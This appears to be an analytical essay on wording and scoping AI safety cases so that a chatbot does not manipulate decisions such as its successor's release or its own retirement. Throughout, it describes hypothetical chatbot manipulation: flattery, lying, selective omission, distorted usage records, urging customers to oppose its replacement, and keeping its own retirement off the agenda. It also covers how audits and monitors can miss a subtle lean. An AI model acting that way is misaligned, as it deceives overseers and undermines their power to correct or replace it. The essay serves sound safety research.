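The sceptic is right that a distorted source somewhere in the background isn't enough for manipulation. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says it is enough that someone changes a person's behaviour through a sequence of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This suggests a stricter test, which is whether the executive would have made a different decision after reading the conversations behind each request. If so, the original decision depended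 on their not knowing what was in those conversations. A reasonable executive who read them would give the flattered user's praise less weight, ignore the false claim and ask the analyst for the other side, but learning that the satisfied user liked short answers would change nothing.

This disclosure test has to assume a reasonable executive, because one who distrusted everything an AI had touched would also discount a sound argument. It also misses open pressure, since an executive who gives in to cancellations may already know why customers are cancelling. Finally, Strudler's phrase "desired effect" implies that somebody wants the effect. If the chatbot only had a habit of flattery, the test shows that the executive was mistaken in a way that matters, but not that anyone set out to mislead them.

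It is also unclear who has been wronged. The flattered user has the most personal complaint, since the chatbot encouraged hopes that the poems didn't justify. If the chatbot also intended the user to write to the company, it used the user's honesty to make its message credible. The executive has lost the chance to make a decision based on fair evidence. Other customers may have to wait longer for a better or safer model, though they never talked to the chatbot about this.

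A safety case can hold that an AI manipulates a decision if it manipulates at least one person on a path to that decision and the decision would otherwise have been different. It then does not have to rank these complaints or decide whether Rudinow's psychiatrist was a victim. Rudinow's example meets the definition because the man tricked the officer and this led to the admission. The definition also needs to cover records, because a chatbot could raise its usage figures by ending every answer with a needless question. That may mislead the executive without doing much to any single user.

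### Three ways to word the claim

The company in the earlier release example promised that its chatbot would not manipulate the release decision. It could give that promise a definite meaning in three ways:

- All influence: the chatbot changes the probability of the decision by at most 5 percentage points.
- Forbidden means: the chatbot does not change the decision by lying, selective omission, empty praise or pressure.
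- Own ends: the chatbot does not change the decision in pursuit of its own goals.

A limit on all influence requires no theory of manipulation, but it would count the satisfied user. Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers classify all intentional influence as manipulative. They object that a system which chooses maths exercises for students is supposed to change what the students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. A limit on the effect of reversing the chatbot's lean is more reasonable, because the chatbot's answers can stay short whichever way it leans. But this limit would still count some helpful leans, such as a lean towards more testing that uncovers a real flaw.

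The wording about the system's own ends is closest to what worries many safety researchers. Dassanayake and colleagues include the system's goals in their definition, and *AI Deception* (2025) describes systems that induce false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes". Unlike a list of forbidden means, this wording would cover a chatbot that was useful only to become irreplaceable. But "self-beneficial" is ambiguous. If the outcome only has to favour the system, the satisfied user's letter qualifies, because it helps to keep the old model in service. If the system has to pursue the outcome, GPT-4o's flattery probably doesn't qualify. Nor does a chatbot that follows an employee's secret instructions to sway a colleague. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) covers that last case by defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which could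 be someone else's.

Forbidden methods are easier to check for, because reviewers can look for many of them in transcripts without knowing the system's goals. It may also be unnecessary to agree on a definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, it matters more to identify which feature of an influence led someone to call it manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem.

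Noggle doubts that any list of techniques can define manipulation. A vivid description of starving children can be a sincere moral appeal or a way of playing on someone's feelings, depending on what the speaker is trying to do. Omission is particularly difficult to judge because every summary leaves something out. A practical rule would forbid the chatbot from choosing what to omit based on the outcome it favours. The company could test this by swapping the two models' names in the analyst's data. If the chatbot still left out the reasons against whichever model had its own name, it would have broken the rule.

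For most safety cases, forbidden means look like the best basis for the main claim, since they can cover the first three people without counting the satisfied user. The limit on the chatbot's lean is a useful second claim in case somebody forgot to list a technique. Whether the chatbot pursues goals of its own belongs in a third claim, which needs the kind of evidence that supports a trustworthiness argument. The company's promise might then read:

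"During this release round, the chatbot will not change the release decision by lying to anyone who could affect it directly or through others, omitting facts to suit the outcome it favours, giving praise that conflicts with its own assessment, using guilt or threats, or distorting a record. This holds whether or not it intends to change the decision. If the chatbot favoured the opposite outcome, the probability of release would change by at most 5 percentage points."

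This wording still doesn't cover the misinformed user if the chatbot made an honest mistake. To cover that case, the company would have to replace "lying to" with "making false statements to" and show that the chatbot's ordinary errors about itself and its successor are too rare, or too easy to correct, to change the decision.

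## What would coverage by decision cost, and can the two approaches be combined?

The company's promise covers anyone who could affect the release decision "directly or through others", and most of the work comes from covering indirect influence. The company has to consider chains of people it has never met, and it may want to know what happened in conversations that it has good reason not to read. Coverage by partner involves less of this work, and it protects people whose problems never reach a decision-maker. A developer can combine the two approaches if it keeps the list of decisions short.

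### 155 chains for one decision

Suppose the chatbot's output goes directly to five groups: staff, contractors, outside auditors, customers, and people who read text that it drafted for somebody else. Its influence could reach the executives through one person, two or three, and each of those people could belong to any of the five groups, since one customer can persuade another. The number of possible chains is:

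5 + 5² + 5³ = 5 + 25 + 125 = 155

Ten protected decisions would have 1,550 chains, whereas coverage by partner needs only five claims. Allowing chains of four people would add 625 chains per decision.

Most of these chains transmit no influence, because auditors rarely persuade customers who then persuade contractors. But the company still has to decide which ones to ignore, and it can shorten the work in three ways.

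The company could protect only high-stakes decisions. Protecting three decisions instead of ten would leave 465 chains. But a small decision can settle a large one, as the choice of a productivity measure did in the farming trial. Before dropping a decision from the list, the company should check whether a protected decision depends on it.

The company could also leave out decisions that are easy to reverse, such as launching an update that it can withdraw within days. But somebody has to notice the mistake and want to correct it, and the influence that produced the decision may persist, as users' attachment to GPT-4o did. The company should treat a decision as reversible only if it can name the person who would notice an error and show that this person's information doesn't come through the chatbot.

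Checking the bottlenecks that many chains share saves the most effort. Of the 155 chains, 31 begin with a customer. The company's rule that enthusiasm cannot excuse a failed test deals with most of those 31 at once, however many people passed the enthusiasm along. If the executives accept advice only from staff, a good check on what staff submit will cover every chain.

Anthropic's February risk report relies on shared safeguards in this way. Its arguments for all eight pathways use both evidence that the model lacks the propensity for sabotage and monitoring of what the model does. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that one error can weaken all eight arguments, for example if the alignment audits were wrong about the model's propensities.

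Anthropic also argues that swaying a government would take misbehaviour across many interactions, which audits should reveal. This is a good reason to discount the risk from a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, but it is weaker for a lean, which affects many interactions and looks like ordinary judgement in each.

Feakins and colleagues explain that under British safety law, the owner of a risk should make it "as low as reasonably practicable", and can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The company might therefore spend ten minutes on an unlikely chain and a month on the marking of the successor's tests. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the principle also helps when the possible harm is so great that it looks infinite. That works only if the developer puts a finite figure on the harm, because no effort is disproportionate to an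 infinite loss.

### Questions that nobody raises

A list of decisions can be as incomplete as a list of people, and even a careful developer revises its lists. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report listed nine pathways. Its 2026 list had eight and omitted the earlier pathway on leaks that sabotage the developer.

Inside a company, though, decisions are easier to list than people, because minutes, budgets and sign-offs record them. Two teams could each list the company's important decisions without consulting the other. Suppose one team lists 12, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches of animals to estimate a whole population, and the same formula gives:

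12 × 10 / 8 = 15 decisions

The teams have found 14 decisions between them, so they have probably missed about one. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because both teams will think of the obvious decisions first.

Neither team will list a decision that never comes up. Suppose the chatbot prepares the executives' agenda and summarises safety incidents, but never presents its own incidents as a reason to consider retiring it. Nobody proposes retirement, so the executives never vote on it. Every vote they do hold could be free of manipulation, and the chatbot would still stay in service.

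The company can close part of this gap by defining the decision by a date instead of a meeting. "Whether the chatbot is still in service on 1 July" has an answer even if nobody discusses it, so the company can ask how much the chatbot's lean affects that answer. It could also require a vote every six months on whether to keep the chatbot, and have someone who doesn't use the chatbot write the case for retiring it. These measures only work for questions somebody can foresee, so they don't cover options nobody has thought of, such as a safer design that the chatbot never mentioned.

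The list also needs conditions for reopening it. In February, Anthropic named circumstances that would call its assessment into doubt, including credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relied on any language model heavily enough for the model to strongly influence high-stakes decisions. The company could adopt a similar condition for itself and review its list whenever a committee starts using AI to set its agenda.

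### Tracing influence without reading everyone's conversations

The company would have to read a customer's conversation, identify the customer and match the conversation to the customer's letter to trace influence from one to the other. Doing this for every customer who might write would be mass surveillance. If the customer were a government, the company would be watching officials prepare their decisions.

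Developers can instead analyse conversations in aggregate. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, outside researchers did this with a tool called Anthropic Insights. They write questions, Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample, and the tool groups the answers. The researchers see only the groups and their sizes. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

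In the pilot, the Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people delegated tasks to Claude that affect others or are hard to undo. They did this most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote. A developer making a safety case could use these findings to decide where to look for influence on decisions, although they don't show whether Claude's advice changed any.

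The outside studies were slow. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the partnerships began in February, six months before publication, and the researchers had about 60 days to analyse their results. A company that wanted an independent study before a release vote might have to commission it before the successor was finished. Anthropic's own teams can refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams could not, because every new dataset needed a privacy review. The company could therefore get answers sooner by doing the study itself, but readers would have less reason to trust the results.

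Several features of the pilot also make it unsuitable for tracing paths:

- Each study drew its own random sample, so nobody could follow a person from one month to the next.
- The samples left out customers on Team and Enterprise plans and those who use the API, so they reveal little about how companies and public bodies use Claude.
- The tool drops any group with too few people in it. A minister's six advisers would be such a group.

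Nobody can read the conversations to check the results, so a badly worded question can seriously distort the findings. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It also warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question assumes one, and may describe mere agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

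Here the tool would also be using Claude to judge whether Claude manipulates people. The warnings suggest that the tool tends to find too much fault, but Anthropic has published accuracy figures only for questions about a conversation's topic, not for judgements of the model's behaviour.

It would work better to ask a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot encouraged the user to oppose its replacement, with "yes", "no" and "the subject did not come up" as the possible answers. If the subject came up in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain only about 25 relevant ones, so the company should first select conversations on that subject. To check the answers, it would need some conversations that people can read. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US digital-rights group CDT, recommends tools that let users donate their records to researchers. Donors would have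 consented, but they might not be typical users, and campaigners for a chatbot might donate only the conversations that make it look good.

Aggregate analysis also carries privacy risk. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that the team's audit did not consider a strong enough attacker and that such tools need formal privacy guarantees.

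Better tools would not remove the conflict with privacy. Anthropic counts it as a privacy harm if someone can link an identifiable person to what they discussed with Claude, or an identifiable organisation to an activity that isn't public. Tracing influence from conversations to a named minister would do both. The best reply is that the company can often protect a decision without seeing the conversations that might have influenced it. For example, it can confirm from the minutes that the executives ignored enthusiasm for a successor model that had failed its tests, without reading any customer's conversations.

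### Complaints that a developer would like to dismiss

Coverage by decision gives a developer an excuse to ignore its critics. Anyone who complains about losing a chatbot has probably used it, so the developer can suggest that the chatbot manipulated them into complaining. OpenAI could have used this argument to dismiss the petition for GPT-4o and the complaints of the designers who had built their work around the model.

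Judging arguments on their merits removes much of this excuse. If a designer writes that the replacement has broken a working method, the company can check whether that is true, whoever helped to write the letter. The origin matters more when counting signatures. Twenty thousand signatures are weaker evidence of what people want if one chatbot asked everyone to sign. The company could therefore give the total less weight and still answer every distinct argument.

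If a company discounts customers' complaints because its chatbot may have influenced them, it should also discount favourable ratings from the same customers. It would then lose some of its best evidence for launching new versions whenever it used the excuse, which should discourage it from doing so.

The company would still be judging complaints against itself, so an outsider should check a random sample of those it discounted. METR already reviews Anthropic's risk reports and can disagree with them publicly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February argument for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

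The terms of the 2026 pilot would suit a review of complaints. Anthropic could check the researchers' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. When Anthropic altered or withheld a group of conversations, it told the researchers why, and these groups made up less than 5 per cent of the conversations in each study.

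A right to request a review is not enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but did not, as thezvi notes. Anthropic's safety case could make the review automatic whenever the company discounts complaints about a protected decision.

### Harm that reaches no decision-maker

Suppose the chatbot persuades a lonely customer that their friends are all hostile, and the customer stops seeing them. The customer doesn't write to the company or sign anything, and the manipulation changes none of the protected decisions. This would therefore count as a success under a safety case that covers only those decisions.

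There could be many such cases. Sharma and colleagues found signs of users acting against their own values at a rate that would mean 18,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize safety cases that cover only catastrophes. Sycophancy can cause psychological harm or amplify bias, but a definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths leaves these harms out.

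Coverage by decision could include customers' own choices, such as whether to cut off a friend or stop taking a medicine. But millions of customers make such choices, and the company can't trace the inputs to each one. It would have to make a general claim that the chatbot does not manipulate customers into harming themselves, which is coverage by partner. This is the only objection to coverage by decision that has no good reply, and it is a strong reason to keep the partner claims.

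### Who answers for a ministry's decision?

Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule on how long companies must keep old chatbots available. It invites public comments, and thousands of one company's customers respond, many with help from its chatbot. The company can't see how officials weigh the responses, and in a democracy it shouldn't have any control over that. So it can't promise that the chatbot won't manipulate the result.

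The ministry's decision needs two risk owners: the company for the chatbot, and the ministry for its own procedure. The company could, for example, ask the chatbot to draft comments for and against the rule and check that they are equally persuasive. The ministry could have officials weigh the arguments instead of counting responses, and read some of the original comments as well as any AI summary.

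The company should state in its safety case what it assumes about the ministry's procedure, and the ministry should confirm the assumption in writing. If the ministry won't, the company should claim only that the chatbot's drafts are balanced. Anthropic rates its own monitoring of government use as a weak safeguard, but it expects government users to have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations. A written agreement would make someone responsible for looking for them.

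Nobody can take ownership of public opinion in this way. If citizens change their minds after talking to a chatbot and vote accordingly, neither the company nor the ministry has the right to correct the result. The company can answer only for how the chatbot treated the people it talked to, which is again a partner claim.

### A table of partners and decisions

A combined design would use partner claims for harm to the partners themselves and decision claims for a short list of high-stakes decisions. For each group of partners, the company would claim that the chatbot does not manipulate members into acts that seriously harm them. For each protected decision, it would promise that the chatbot does not use forbidden means and that its lean stays within the set limit.

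A table can connect the two. Each row is a group that receives the chatbot's output directly, and each decision has a column. A cell where they meet stands for the 31 chains that begin with that group and end at that decision. In this invented example, the company protects the release of the successor, the retirement of the current chatbot and the ministry's rule:

| Group | Harm to the group itself | Release of the successor | Retirement of the current chatbot | The ministry's rule |
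|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Trials with volunteers | Planted failures, and a verdict written before reading the AI's summary | Usage report checked against raw data | Company's comments rewritten by someone who has not used the chatbot |
| Contractors | Trials with volunteers | Second opinion on a sample of the answers they grade | Reason only | Reason only |
| Auditors | Trials with volunteers | Tests that auditors run without the chatbot | Reason only | Reason only |
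| Customers | Paid trials and a sample of real conversations | Minutes showing that demand did not excuse a failed test | Tests of whether the chatbot urges customers to object | Balance of the chatbot's drafts, and the ministry's written agreement |
| Readers of drafted text | Trials with AI-written letters | Reason only | Reason only | Balance of the drafts that officials receive |

Nine of the 15 cells under the decisions need evidence. For the other six, the company writes down why it expects no important path, but those reasons can become false. For example, the company assumes in the auditors' cell under the ministry's rule that no auditor advises the ministry. If an auditor joined an expert panel, the company would need evidence for that cell. An outside reviewer could choose two of the six cells in each release round and try to find a path.

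The cell for customers and the retirement decision is the most difficult. If the company is retiring the chatbot because it is dangerous, customers' sincere objections could delay the retirement date even if evidence shows that the chatbot doesn't urge them to object. The company could decide in advance that objections can change what help customers receive, such as a tool for moving their work, but can change the date only if they reveal a mistake in the safety finding.

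The company cannot clear a column just by clearing each of its cells, because small effects add up and paths interact. It also needs to test the chatbot's total effect on the decision. It can try to do this for release and retirement by using practice committees. Only the ministry could run such a test for its rule, and until it does, the company should claim no more about that column than the cells support.

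The rows help the company set limits. If it also used customers' ratings to choose between versions of the chatbot, the limit on manipulation might have to be far lower for the launch decision than for the partner claim, as in the earlier example with 4 million ratings. With both limits in the same row, the company would see that the partner trials were too lax for the launch decision.

Grading the evidence would also help. In its February summary of its eight pathways, Anthropic rates each safeguard as strong, moderate or weak. For government decisions, it rates the model's lack of propensity as strong, the model's limited role in government as moderate, and monitoring as weak. Grades like these would show the company's executives which cells rely on a single good safeguard.

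### The workload of the three designs

With the same five groups and three decisions, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Partner claims | Cells needing evidence | Tests of a whole decision | Total | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by partner | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Influence that harms no partner but changes a decision |
| Coverage by decision | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 | Harm that affects no protected decision |
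| Combined | 5 | 9 | 3 | 17 | Groups and decisions missing from both lists |

The combined design requires more than three times as many pieces of work as coverage by partner, but far fewer than the 465 needed to examine each chain separately. With ten decisions and no empty cells, it would need 5 + 50 + 10 = 65 pieces, so the number of decisions on the list affects the workload more than anything else the company controls.

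The totals don't show how much the effort varies. Checking minutes might take an afternoon, while a trial with practice committees could involve thousands of people. The three tests of whole decisions would therefore account for most of the combined design's extra expense, and if the limit is as tight as 5 percentage points, the company may be able to afford them only on close cases. Some evidence would serve two purposes. For example, a trial that compares flattering answers with plain ones would support the customers' partner claim and also show how far flattery distorts customers' ratings.

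A developer with less money could begin with the five partner claims and the release column, which would take ten pieces of work: five claims, four cells and one test. It would have to state plainly in its safety case that the case does not cover the chatbot's influence on its own retirement or on the law.
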